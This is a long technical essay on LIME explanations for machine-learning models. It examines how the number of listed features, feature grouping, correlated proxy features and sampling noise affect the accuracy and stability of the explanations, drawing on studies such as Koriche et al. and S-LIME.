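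The estimate for Adult is more reliable than the one for the drug-response data. The solver proved its answer optimal for every input on the datasets with up to 69 features, but for only two of the 60 inputs on the larger datasets. The best possible error with five weights on the drug-response data could therefore be lower than 0.018. The lower bound may also be too low there, because it was measured on the same 5,000 samples used to fit about 1,400 weights. In ordinary least squares with that many weights, the error on new samples would be nearly twice as large. The five-weight surrogates' average errors on new samples were within 0.005 of the original ones on every dataset.

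A longer explanation can still be inaccurate if the method fits its weights to a different neighbourhood. Koriche and colleagues also ran MAPLE, an older method with no limit on the number of features, which uses a random forest to determine which samples count as close. On the Adult dataset, its error was 0.269, higher than that of a surrogate that always outputs 0.

### Anchoring

LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver on 13 of the 16 datasets. This is possible because Koriche and colleagues require the solver's surrogate to match the complex model's output exactly at the input being explained, a condition called anchoring that LIME does not impose. Anchoring makes the surrogate correct for that input but a little less accurate on average elsewhere. For example, the best surrogate for "never fails" was not anchored, because it gave 0.75 for the full sentence and the model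 gave 1. Forcing it to give 1 changes the weights from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers R² from 0.67 to 0.56.

LIME's surrogate did not match the model's output at the explained input in any of the 160 tasks. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on Medical Charges to 0.783 on Nomao. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was above 1, which puts the surrogate's output closer to the wrong label. (The paper says such a gap exceeds the distance between the two classes, but that distance is 2.) LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to be larger when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.92.

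The gap on Nomao is less surprising given how far the samples were from the input. Each of the 149 features had a 27% chance of being flipped, so a typical sample differed from the input in about 40 features. LIME fitted its five weights to those samples, and the input was an extreme case among them.

### Relevance error

Koriche and colleagues care more about what they call relevance error than about fidelity. They consider only the neighbours for which the surrogate gives the same output as for the original input, and measure how much the complex model's outputs for them differ from its output for the original. Unless some weights cancel, these are the neighbours that match the original on every listed feature. For a classifier, relevance error is the share of these neighbours that the complex model labels differently from the original. If an explanation of an approved loan lists five facts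 about the applicant, a relevance error of 0.10 means that the model would refuse 10% of the neighbours with the same five facts.

Anchoring limits how large the relevance error can be relative to the fidelity error. If each feature has a 27% chance of being flipped, about 21% of neighbours match the original on five given features (0.73⁵). An anchored surrogate gives all these neighbours the original's output, so its error on them is the relevance error. Because they make up at least 21% of the neighbourhood, the relevance error can be at most about 4.8 times the fidelity error. LIME has no such guarantee, and on the drug-response data its relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error.

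LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on Medical Charges. The median ratio of LIME's error to the solver's was 1.3. On Nomao, about 41% of the cases that matched LIME's list got the other label, compared with 23% for the solver's list. Each average comes from only ten inputs and varies widely, so any single dataset is weak evidence. But if the methods were equally good, the same one would have the lower error on all 15 datasets only about once in 16,000 times.

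The study then varied the budget from one to eight features on four datasets. For the anchored methods, relevance error fell with every increase, even though each additional feature also reduces the number of neighbours that match. LIME's relevance error was higher at every budget, by a factor of about 1.3 on California Housing and Student Performance and 1.5 on Adult. On COMPAS, LIME's error rose and fell as the budget increased, and at a budget of eight it was roughly four times the solver's.

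More samples did not help LIME either. The anchored methods stopped improving at 1,000 samples on the two regression datasets and at 5,000 on Adult and COMPAS. With 100 samples, they had a lower relevance error than LIME had with 100,000. A smaller neighbourhood did help, except on COMPAS. When the chance of flipping a feature fell from 50% to about 15%, relevance error with five weights fell to about a third of its previous level on Adult for every method, and by a factor of about 1.7 on the regression datasets.

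### How far to trust the comparison

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran designed the methods that won, and they designed them to improve relevance. Their earlier paper also reported an advantage over LIME (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2025, *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models*), so an independent replication would be more useful than a third study from the same group. They have published their code, so other researchers can attempt a replication.

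The paper also does not state whether its gap calculation for LIME includes the baseline. In the anchored methods, the baseline counts as one of the five weights. The paper reports exactly five non-zero weights for LIME too, but the lime package returns the baseline separately. If the calculation leaves it out, the gaps would be meaningless, because the baseline is part of the surrogate's output.

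The fidelity errors suggest that the calculation included LIME's baseline. Leaving out a baseline big enough to cause Nomao's average gap of 0.783 would by itself add at least 0.783²/4 ≈ 0.15 to the fidelity error. LIME's total error on Nomao was 0.190, so less than 0.04 would remain for everything else, but even the dense anchored surrogate had an error of 0.124. LIME's baseline was more likely included in the calculation but not in the count. In that case, LIME had five features and a baseline while its rivals had five weights in all, and some of its fidelity advantage comes from the extra number instead of the missing anchor.

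The results on relevance do not depend on the baseline, because adding a constant to all of the surrogate's outputs does not change which neighbours share an output with the original.

It is less clear that a lower relevance error makes a better explanation. If no weights cancel, relevance depends on which features are listed, not on their weights. LIME lists features with large effects, including those that count against the prediction. Suppose a model approves a loan because of the applicant's income and years of employment, despite a recent missed payment. If LIME lists the missed payment, relevance error will probably rise, because the model refuses more of the neighbours who have also missed one. An anchored surrogate has to add up to the approval, which favours features that support approval.

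This may be why longer lists did not reliably help LIME on COMPAS, though Koriche and colleagues did not test it. The lime package also switches selection methods, but that is a less likely cause because the methods agree on independent, equally varying features like these. The anchored list would better serve an applicant who wants to know what is sufficient for approval, but one who wants to know what nearly led to a refusal needs a list that includes the missed payment.

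Every yes-or-no feature in the samples flips independently, so a house in the California data can fall into two income ranges at once, or into none. No such rows appeared in the networks' training data, so the errors partly reflect how the networks behave on impossible inputs.

### Other measurements of length and accuracy

The sweep from one to eight weights measures relevance, so it does not show how fast fidelity improves with K. Butler and colleagues provide closer evidence. They ranked the terms of their surrogates by size and found that matching the full surrogate's R² took about 200 terms on both film reviews and image captions. Many of those terms may be combinations of features, so the number is not directly comparable with K. Still, it suggests that when a language model processes a review of 256 to 512 words, the signal is spread over far more terms than the five or ten in a typical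 LIME chart. The share of the signal that the first ten terms would capture depends on how quickly the terms shrink.

Some papers use "fidelity" to mean something other than local accuracy. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures it by removing the top-ranked features from the input and observing how the prediction changes. This tests whether LIME put the most influential features first, not how closely its surrogate tracks the model. LIME's score for a neural network fell from 0.984 with three features to 0.957 with ten and 0.734 with 82, but this drop does not show that the longer explanation is less accurate. For an XGBoost model, another kind of tree ensemble, the score was about 0.62 whether the test removed three features or 82.

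## What counts as one feature, and what does it mean when a feature is missing?

A feature budget limits the number of units in an explanation, but someone has to decide before LIME runs what counts as a unit. "Five features" can mean five words, five patches of a photograph, or five yes-or-no facts about only two attributes of a person.

The Adult dataset, a set of US census records for predicting income, shows how much it matters what counts as one feature. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes each person by 12 attributes, such as age and occupation. Its classifier uses 106 columns, because one-hot encoding replaces each categorical attribute with one yes-or-no column per category. Koriche and colleagues turned the same dataset into 42 yes-or-no features. A LIME explanation that shows five features therefore includes 42% of Patel's attributes,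 12% of Koriche's features, or 5% of Patel's columns.

Patel had LIME explain the 12 attributes because occupation alone would otherwise get 15 weights. With one-hot columns, an explanation for a salesperson could list "works in sales", "is not a manager" and "is not a technician" as three features, although all three follow from one fact. The five-feature explanation from the GitHub issue probably has this problem. Two of its rows are "Annual=0" and "Daily=0", which look like columns of a single attribute, subscription type. The reader learns two types that the customer doesn't have, but not which type the customer has.

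By default, LIME's unit for a numerical column is a quartile range. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* notes that the explanation therefore concerns a range of values ("feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8"), not the variable itself. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the probability of approval for each step up in income quartile. LIME draws the ranges uniformly at random, according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), so the weight compares the applicant's own quartile with the average of the other three. This weight is −0.20 in the lowest quartile, −0.07 in the second, 0.07 in the third and 0.20 in the highest. The model treats income the same way for everyone, but income gets only a third as much weight for applicants in the middle two quartiles, so it is more likely to be missing from their explanations.

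Changing how a feature is measured does not always change the explanation. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before the classifier received it, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges and two ways of drawing them. Across 120 people, LIME's weight for age changed by more than it usually varies between runs in only two of the six conditions, and the ranking of features hardly changed. But age remained one unit, so Patel did not test what happens when one attribute becomes 15 units.

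### Image patches

Photographs have no natural units, so an algorithm has to cut them into patches. With 50 equal patches, a list of five patches covers a tenth of the picture, and with 200 it covers a fortieth. A finer segmentation can also change which object ranks first. Suppose a dog's face raises the output by 0.40 and a ball raises it by 0.15. The face ranks first when each is one patch. But if the algorithm cuts the face into four patches that contribute 0.10 each, the ball ranks first, even though the model has not changed.

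Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four algorithms for dividing an image into patches in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. With Quick-Shift, which they say LIME uses, these areas agreed least with those a person had marked. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users outline the patches themselves, partly because large differences in patch size change which areas LIME marks as relevant.

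*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* shows that the wrong units can hide an important feature. It studies a classifier for scanned documents, many of which carry identification codes that give away their class. Earlier research had found that neural networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions on this dataset. When the units were boxes around pieces of text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With patches from SLIC, an algorithm for natural images, the code was among the top five units in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, too low to appear in an explanation of readable length.

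The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because it uses only the 15 documents where text boxes had ranked the code first. It therefore doesn't show how often SLIC ranked the code highly when text boxes did not. But text boxes also gave a better fit, with an average R² of 0.56 against 0.22 for SLIC. The paper's explanation is that SLIC merged the small code with its background. I would still expect a patch containing the whole code to rank highly, because masking it would hide the code, so SLIC may more often have split the code between patches.

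Some causes of a prediction do not correspond to any feature the explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the prediction, however many patches the explanation includes.

### Selecting whole groups

One remedy for split attributes is to select each attribute's columns as a group, most simply by defining the groups before the fit. Patel used the lime package's "categorical_features" setting, which identifies the columns that hold categories. LIME then changes a person's whole occupation at once and gives it one weight. With separate one-hot columns, LIME would also create people with two occupations or none.

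If the columns have to stay separate, the fitting method can keep or drop them together. *LEMON* (2026) fits a LIME-style surrogate with a penalty called the sparse group Lasso:

λ(1 − ρ) · Σ τₘ‖βₘ‖ + λρ · Σ |β|,

where β stands for the weights, βₘ for the weights in group m, and ‖βₘ‖ for the square root of the sum of their squares. This root does for a group what the absolute value does for a single weight in the ordinary Lasso, so it can set every weight in the group to zero at once. The second term removes individual weights within the groups that remain. The setting ρ controls the balance: at 1 the penalty is the ordinary Lasso, and at 0 only the group term is left. The factors τₘ correct for differences in size and variance, so that large groups don't have an advantage.

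*LEMON*'s groups are whole types of input, such as text or images, but the same penalty would work for the 15 occupation columns. The penalty doesn't set a hard cap on the number of groups, so to use a budget of K groups, one could relax it until K groups had entered the model, or run forward selection one group at a time.

*Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) made a similar change for three prediction tasks in emergency medicine. Selecting individual columns is undesirable with one-hot encoding, so the researchers adapted every method in their comparison to work with groups. For two methods that score individual features, they summed the scores within each group.

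Grouping makes K count attributes instead of columns, but someone still has to choose the groups. A designer could put income, savings and debt into one group called "finances" and count it as one feature. The list would look shorter, but the underlying model would be no simpler.

### Why a feature can be missing

A feature may be missing because it has no effect near the input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that features the model doesn't use get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. But a feature the model does use can also get a weight of zero. If the model's average output is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 in the four quartiles of age, a person in the second quartile gets a weight of zero for age, because the other three quartiles also average 0.3.

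A feature may also be missing because its effect is too small to make the list, but how small is too small depends on the other features. In the earlier example with 20 equal weights, the sixth feature matters exactly as much as the five on the list, and only chance or column order leaves it out.

In other cases, the selection rule excludes a feature that matters. When features are correlated, different rules can select different features. The lime package's image display shows only patches with positive weights by default, so a patch with a large negative weight does not appear.

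Finally, another feature may have taken its place. This is the hardest case to notice because the explanation can fit the model very well.

### How one feature stands in for another

Suppose a model adds two standardised features, each with a weight of 0.5, so that y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The features have a correlation of 0.8. If the explanation can show only x₁, the refit gives it a weight of

0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

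x₁'s own effect accounts for 0.5 of this 0.9. The other 0.4 is 80% of the effect of x₂, the hidden feature. The variance of y is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.9, so R² is 0.9²/0.9 = 0.9, and a reader would see one feature with an excellent fit.

The weight of 0.9 is right for predicting the output when the two features vary together as they do in the samples, but if x₁ alone changes, the output rises by only 0.5 per unit. Skipping the refit and keeping the full surrogate's weight of 0.5 would describe x₁'s own effect correctly, but R² would fall to 0.72. More generally, *bLIMEy* (2019) recommends a linear surrogate for measuring feature importance only if the features are on the same scale and "reasonably" independent.

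This example requires a sampler that preserves the correlation. If the columns were sampled independently, as the package does by default, x₁ would get a weight of 0.5 and R² would be 0.5. The explanation would still omit x₂, but the poor fit would be a warning. However, changing columns independently creates unrealistic rows. According to Patel, Slack and colleagues showed that someone can exploit such rows to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME explanations. Patel also cites a paper by Chen and colleagues that describes the choice as "true to the model or true to the data", and argues that neither is right for every question.

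### What an auditor can conclude

Now suppose x₁ is a score for an applicant's postcode and x₂ records membership of a protected group, such as an ethnic minority. An auditor receives an explanation of a refused loan with one row, "postcode: 0.9". At least three different models could have produced it, if the samples preserve the correlation of 0.8:

| What the model uses | Weight shown for postcode | R² |
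|---|---|---|
| Postcode (0.5) and group membership (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Postcode only (0.9) | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Group membership only (1.125), which the designer left out of the surrogate's features | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The auditor can conclude that postcode predicts the model's output well near this applicant and deserves further investigation. They cannot conclude that the model ignores group membership just because the explanation omits it, or tell from postcode's weight how much postcode matters on its own. R² differs between the three models here, but in a real audit, nonlinearity and other features would also lower it, so the auditor could not use it to tell which model they had.

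With access to the model, the auditor can change group membership and hold everything else fixed. The output would change by 0.5 per standard deviation in the first model, not at all in the second, and by 1.125 in the third. This test detects direct use of group membership, but the postcode-only model would pass it. Applicants who differ by one standard deviation in group membership still differ by 0.72 in their average output from that model (0.9 × 0.8), because the groups tend to live in different places. To find that difference, the auditor has to compare outcomes between the groups. No local explanation of the postcode-only model, however long, would list group membership as a feature it uses, because the model doesn't use it directly.

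### The case for leaving things out

The opposing view is that omission is normal, because every explanation is selective. Tim Miller argues this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. He concludes that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, and that they choose one or two causes from a very large number. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that listeners can usually fill in the rest from what they already know.

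Miller also describes evidence that extra information can do harm. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, participants predicted the grades of a student who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Those who also received irrelevant facts about the student made less extreme predictions. In a later experiment, this effect disappeared when researchers said they had picked the facts at random. People apparently assume that whatever someone chooses to tell them is relevant. A list of fifteen features could therefore make a reader give too little weight to the two that matter.

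I find this a convincing argument for short explanations, but it depends on how the explainer selects features. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that relevance depends on the listener's interests and expectations as well as statistical weight. LIME selects features by statistical fit or weight and has no information about what the reader wants to know.

The difference matters because listeners also learn from what a speaker leaves out. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who arrives late to meet Charlie and finds him cross. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also upset about a forgotten birthday. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and says "because you were late". Bob can infer that the birthday played no part, because Alice would otherwise have mentioned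 it.

This inference depends on how Alice chooses what to mention, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose Bob initially thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the birthday matters. If Alice would always mention the birthday when it matters, her answer makes Bob certain that it doesn't. If she would pick between two real causes at random, the probability that the birthday is irrelevant rises only to 2/3. If she would mention lateness in either case, Bob learns nothing about the birthday. An explanation that shows postcode whether or not group membership matters is like the last case, so it gives readers no reason to conclude that group membership is irrelevant, as a helpful friend's answer might.

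### Do readers take a missing feature to be unused?

Miller warns designers to consider what people might wrongly infer from an explanation, and several studies suggest that people infer a lot. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation. For some statements, the right answer was that the explanation did not contain the information needed to judge them. Participants did best on these with counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest input change that would alter the outcome, but their accuracy was still only 39%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. With feature importance charts, people who wrongly thought they could answer were more confident than those who recognised they couldn't.

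For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people and showed them explanations of a decision about a credit card limit. Seven took the features in the smallest counterfactual change to be the most important. One also treated a feature's absence from that change as evidence, arguing that the number of loans had helped the applicant partly because it did not need to change.

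The closest evidence comes from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), in which participants judged which features of animal images mattered to a model. Twenty-nine of them said they considered the background irrelevant because they saw no change in it in the counterfactual images, although there were subtle changes. The background does seem to have been irrelevant to the model, so these participants were probably right, but their reasoning would fail whenever an explanation leaves out something that matters.

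None of these studies showed people a shortened ranked list and asked about the features left out. The 2023 study used charts of the model's overall behaviour, and the interviews used a model with only six features. Many readers probably assume the model doesn't use a missing feature, but how many do so with a LIME chart is unknown. A simple, direct test would be to show people five of ten features and ask whether changing one of the other five could change the prediction, with "cannot tell" as an option.

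### What an honest short list would report

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. R² is one such estimate. It would reveal when a list covers only a quarter of the signal, but not when one feature is standing in for another, as in the postcode explanation, which has an R² of 0.90.

The omitted weight is more informative in that case. A surrogate with both features gives each a weight of 0.5, so the one-row explanation omits half of the total absolute weight. The explanation could report this share next to R² and name any strongly correlated feature it omits, for example "postcode, which also reflects group membership (correlation 0.8)". This matters because some lay users in *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to present explanations, assumed that the listed features were independent of each other. This remedy is limited because separating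 the two weights takes more samples as the correlation approaches 1, and is impossible when it is exactly 1.

Koriche and colleagues' relevance error takes less statistical knowledge to understand, and a reader doesn't need to know what a surrogate is. For the loan approval that their paper explains with only two conditions, the explanation could show that 2% of applicants who meet both would get a different decision.

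Warning users that unlisted features may still matter could also help. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tested a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't answer their question, says why, and then shows them one that can. In an experiment with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising what an explanation does not cover. Since it provided both the warning and the extra explanation, the result does not show whether a warning alone would work. In the interviews, extra explanations without a warning often failed to correct people's mistakes.

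## Does the same short list come back when the explanation is run again?

LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the input each time it runs, so a second run on the same prediction can produce a different list. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same prediction, for one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 samples and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. The other two varied from run to run.

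### A near tie at the cut-off

Sampling noise is often a small part of a surrogate's total error, but when the number of features is capped, a tiny error in one weight can change which features are listed. Suppose an explanation of a loan decision shows at most five features. Averaged over many runs, income has the fifth-largest weight, 0.12, and savings has the sixth-largest, 0.11. In a single run, each weight typically differs from its average by about 0.01, its standard error.

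If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the estimated gap averages 0.01, with a standard error of √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014. Savings overtakes income when the estimated gap falls below zero, which happens in 24% of runs. Two runs therefore show different lists 36% of the time (2 × 0.24 × 0.76).

| Gap between the weights | Standard error of each | Savings replaces income | Two runs show different lists |
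|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Halving the standard error, as in the second row, takes four times as many samples.

A chart with room for both features would barely change when they swapped ranks, since each bar would move by about 0.01. When the chart shows only five features, income appears with a weight of 0.12 in one run and is missing from the next.

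In the earlier example of a model with 20 equal weights, there is no gap between the weights, so each list of five is a random draw. Two runs have 1.25 features in common on average, no matter how many samples they use.

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result that does not assume normal errors. If the variances of two independent weights add up to at most ε times the squared gap between their averages, the weight with the larger average ranks first with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The bound for a whole list adds up ε over every pair of a listed and an unlisted feature. This guarantee is conservative, giving a probability of at least 87.5% for the gap of 0.04, compared with 99.8% if errors are assumed to be normal.

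### How S-LIME sets the number of samples

The Lasso path can add instability of its own. Zhou and colleagues show this with the model y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.70x₃, which has three independent features and no noise. An ordinary regression on all three would recover the weights exactly in every run. But with 1,000 samples, x₃ entered the Lasso path before x₂ in about 20% of runs, so a two-feature list would have differed in those runs.

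This happens because the penalty shrinks x₁'s weight. Just before the second feature enters, three quarters of x₁'s effect is still in the remaining error, so chance correlations with x₁ add noise to the comparison between x₂ and x₃. Forward selection removes x₁'s effect completely before it chooses again, so its chance of a swap is only about 1.5%.

S-LIME follows the Lasso path but adds a test each time a feature is about to enter:

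1. Draw an initial set of samples (1,000 in the experiments), run them through the complex model and start the path.
2. Find the two candidates with the largest covariances with the remaining error, ĉ₁ and ĉ₂.
3. Test whether the leader would probably lead again in a fresh set of samples of the same size. The condition is ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α · √(2s²/n), where n is the number of samples, s² is the estimated variance of a single sample's contribution to the difference, and Z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 is there because the current run and the imagined repeat both have sampling error.
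4. If the leader passes, let it enter and return to step 2. If not, draw n′ = n · (Z_α/Z)² samples and start again, where Z is the score that the leader did reach, (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂)/√(2s²/n).

The procedure ends when K features have entered. The user also sets a maximum number of samples. If the test would need more, S-LIME runs the path one last time at the maximum, without testing.

In the three-feature model, the gap at the second step is 0.05 and s is about 1.8. With 1,000 samples, the score is about 0.62, and S-LIME would need roughly 7,000 samples. If the gap were half as large, it would need 28,000. If the two weights were equal, no number of samples would reliably be enough, which is why the method needs a maximum sample size.

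### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues measure agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that differ in one feature score 4/6, or 0.67. They took 50 cases from each of two datasets and explained each case 20 times. The first dataset was the breast cancer data, with a random forest as the complex model. The second came from intensive care records, where a recurrent neural network predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 hours, or 600 features.

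| Features in the list | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME was more stable than LIME at every length, and by a wide margin on the sepsis data. But LIME always had 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the breast cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. Zhou and colleagues did not run LIME with that many samples, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the tests rather than the extra samples.

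Another group also found S-LIME more stable than LIME. In *ITL-LIME* (2025), the average Jaccard index across repeated runs rose from 0.79 with LIME to 0.97 with S-LIME in one setting, and from 0.87 to 0.99 in another. The paper's own method scored 1.00 by using real records instead of random copies. Fixing LIME's random seed would also give a perfect score, because it produces the same list every time, but it doesn't make the list any more accurate.

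Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that adding samples and retesting until a test succeeds raises the error rate above the intended one, because each retest is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance. They suggest either using a test designed for repeated use or throwing away the samples behind each failed test. The published S-LIME algorithm draws a new set at each restart, but Zhou and colleagues also suggest reusing the old samples for efficiency, which would bring the problem back.

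A list of K features also involves at least K tests, each of which can give a wrong result. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore ran S-LIME with a stricter threshold, dividing the allowed error rate by K. They used 30 cases from each of five datasets and repeated each explanation 50 times. With K = 2, the procedure verified the ranking on all five datasets, and no case had an error rate above 8%. With K = 5, it failed to verify the ranking on two of the five.

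S-LIME works on the Lasso path, which the lime package uses only on request, although Zhou and colleagues say a similar test would work for forward selection. The package's default of 5,000 samples reduces the noise but does not remove it. When Patel used 5,000 samples on a table with only 12 features, rerunning LIME still changed the ranking more than grouping people's ages into ranges did. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP, a related method that also fits a weighted regression to altered inputs. But KernelSHAP used many more altered inputs, since it averaged each of 1,500 combinations of features over 40 background rows.

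An alternative to drawing more samples is to choose them more carefully. In *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) generate a pool of candidate copies and query the model on those that are both close to the input and most useful for reducing uncertainty about the weights. They report that their explanations are more reproducible than those from several recent LIME variants. By their analysis, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

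### Agreement on features and agreement on weights

Two runs can list the same features with different weights, or different features with matching weights for any they share. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) measure agreement on features and agreement on weights separately in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of the K listed features that two runs have in common, taken over all pairs of runs. Suppose that ten runs agree on four features, and the fifth is income in seven runs and savings in three. Of the 45 pairs, 24 agree completely and 21 share four features out of five, so the VSI is (24 × 1 + 21 × 0.8)/45 = 0.91, or 91 on the index's percentage scale. That score looks reassuring, even though the lists differ in 47% of the pairs.

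The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistent the weights are across runs. For each feature, Visani and colleagues compute a 95% confidence interval for its weight in every run that lists it, then calculate the share of interval pairs that overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares across the features.

CSI can be high even when the weights are imprecise. If two runs estimate the same weight and their intervals are correct, the intervals overlap about 99% of the time. This is true whether the runs use 500 samples or 50,000, because noisier runs have wider intervals. A low CSI therefore suggests that the intervals are too narrow or that the runs are estimating different quantities. The second can happen when features are correlated and the runs list different ones.

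Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a credit model trained on Italian loan data with 20 input features. They ran LIME ten times, listing seven features each time. One choice of neighbourhood width and regression penalty gave consistent explanations, while another gave very different ones for the same customer. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a bank could run them before showing a customer an explanation. Visani and colleagues caution that a stable explanation can still be far from the model's behaviour.

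*OptiLIME* (2020) addresses this by using both indices alongside R² to search for the most stable explanation that still fits well locally. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applies the VSI to models that predict how business processes will unfold. It finds that LIME tends to be less stable on datasets with more distinct sequences of activities, though the correlation is weak (−0.32 for a neural network and −0.09 for XGBoost).

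### The smallest number of queries that could work

Every sample costs a query to the complex model, so it is useful to know how few could ever be enough. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, borrow an answer from the theory of communication. They treat the correct list as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel. The message is one of all the possible sets of K features out of d, and picking out one of them takes about K · log₂(d/K) bits when K is much smaller than d. If a query carries at most C bits, the number of queries T must satisfy

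T > K · log₂(d/K) / C.

With 1,000 features, the numerator is about 38 bits for K = 5 and 66 bits for K = 10. (Counting the sets exactly gives 43 and 78.)

The value of C depends on the noise. For a linear model with normal noise, a query carries ½ · log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance) bits. The minimum for 1,000 features is then roughly:

| Signal variance / noise variance | Bits per query | Queries for K = 5 | Queries for K = 10 |
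|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.66 | 23 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 76 | 133 |
| 1/9 | 0.08 | 503 | 874 |

All of these are well below LIME's default of 5,000, so the bound probably explains little of the instability in ordinary use. Even for the sepsis model, with 600 features and 1,000 queries, the bound would rule out a reliable list of five only if each query gave less than about 0.035 bits of information, which would require the signal's variance to be under 5% of the noise's. Near ties seem at least as likely to cause the instability.

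The bound assumes that exactly K features matter, that their effects are linear, that every set of K features is equally likely beforehand, and that the noise is independent across queries. Success means finding the whole set, so finding only four of five features counts as a failure.

LIME's situation is different because most complex models always give the same output for the same input, so the "noise" is mainly the part of the model that a linear surrogate can't fit. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this part as if it were random. In their simulations with strong curvature and no random noise, the error rates of both regression methods they tested levelled off above zero.

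Using more queries than the minimum does not guarantee the right list either. In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search began to succeed with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. The Lasso needed more, and a regression on all the features needed more still. *GLIME* (2023) proves how many samples are enough for LIME's weights to settle. That number includes a factor of 2⁴ᵈ, about 10²⁴ for 20 features, which makes it far too large to guide practice.

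In the bound, K is the number of features that matter, so the figures for K = 5 and K = 10 describe two different models. They do not show that a list of five is easier to get right than a list of ten for the same model. If ten features matter and the explanation shows the top five, the bound does not cover the choice of those five.

### Is a shorter list more stable?

A short list has fewer entries to get wrong, but its cut-off may fall between two close competitors. Zhou and colleagues built a test function that shows how much the position of the cut-off matters. At the point they explained, its five variables have slopes of about 18, 11.3, 10.9, 5.2 and 5.0. LIME's average Jaccard index was 1.0 for one feature, 0.82 for two, 1.0 for three and 0.79 for four. The two low scores are exactly where the cut-off separates near-equal slopes. (For five features the score was 1.0, as it had to be,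 because there are only five.)

The same thing happened with real data. For one breast cancer case, the index was 0.61 for a single feature but 1.0 for two and for three. The top two features were the same in every run, so they must have been swapping places. A split of 15 runs to 5 would give an index of 0.61. The explanation would therefore have looked unstable to a reader who asked for one feature, but not to one who asked for two.

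Averaged over 50 cases, though, LIME's shorter lists were more stable on both datasets. The difference is larger than the Jaccard scores suggest. On the breast cancer data, a score of 0.90 for one feature means that 90% of pairs of runs selected the same feature. A score of 0.80 for five features could mean that only 40% of pairs had identical lists, if the lists in each remaining pair differed in one feature.

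Overlap scores can also make long lists look more stable than they are. Two random lists of K features drawn from d share K/d of their entries on average, which is 17% for five features out of 30 and 67% for 20. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), which studied importance rankings for whole models, found that stability scores rose with K and attributed this to longer lists including more noise features.

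Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, avoid this problem by checking how much the weights of listed and unlisted features overlap across repeated runs. They ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets to get a distribution of weights for every feature. A list passes if no listed feature's distribution overlaps much with any unlisted feature's. For two normal distributions of equal width, their threshold corresponds to the two features swapping order in about 3% of runs.

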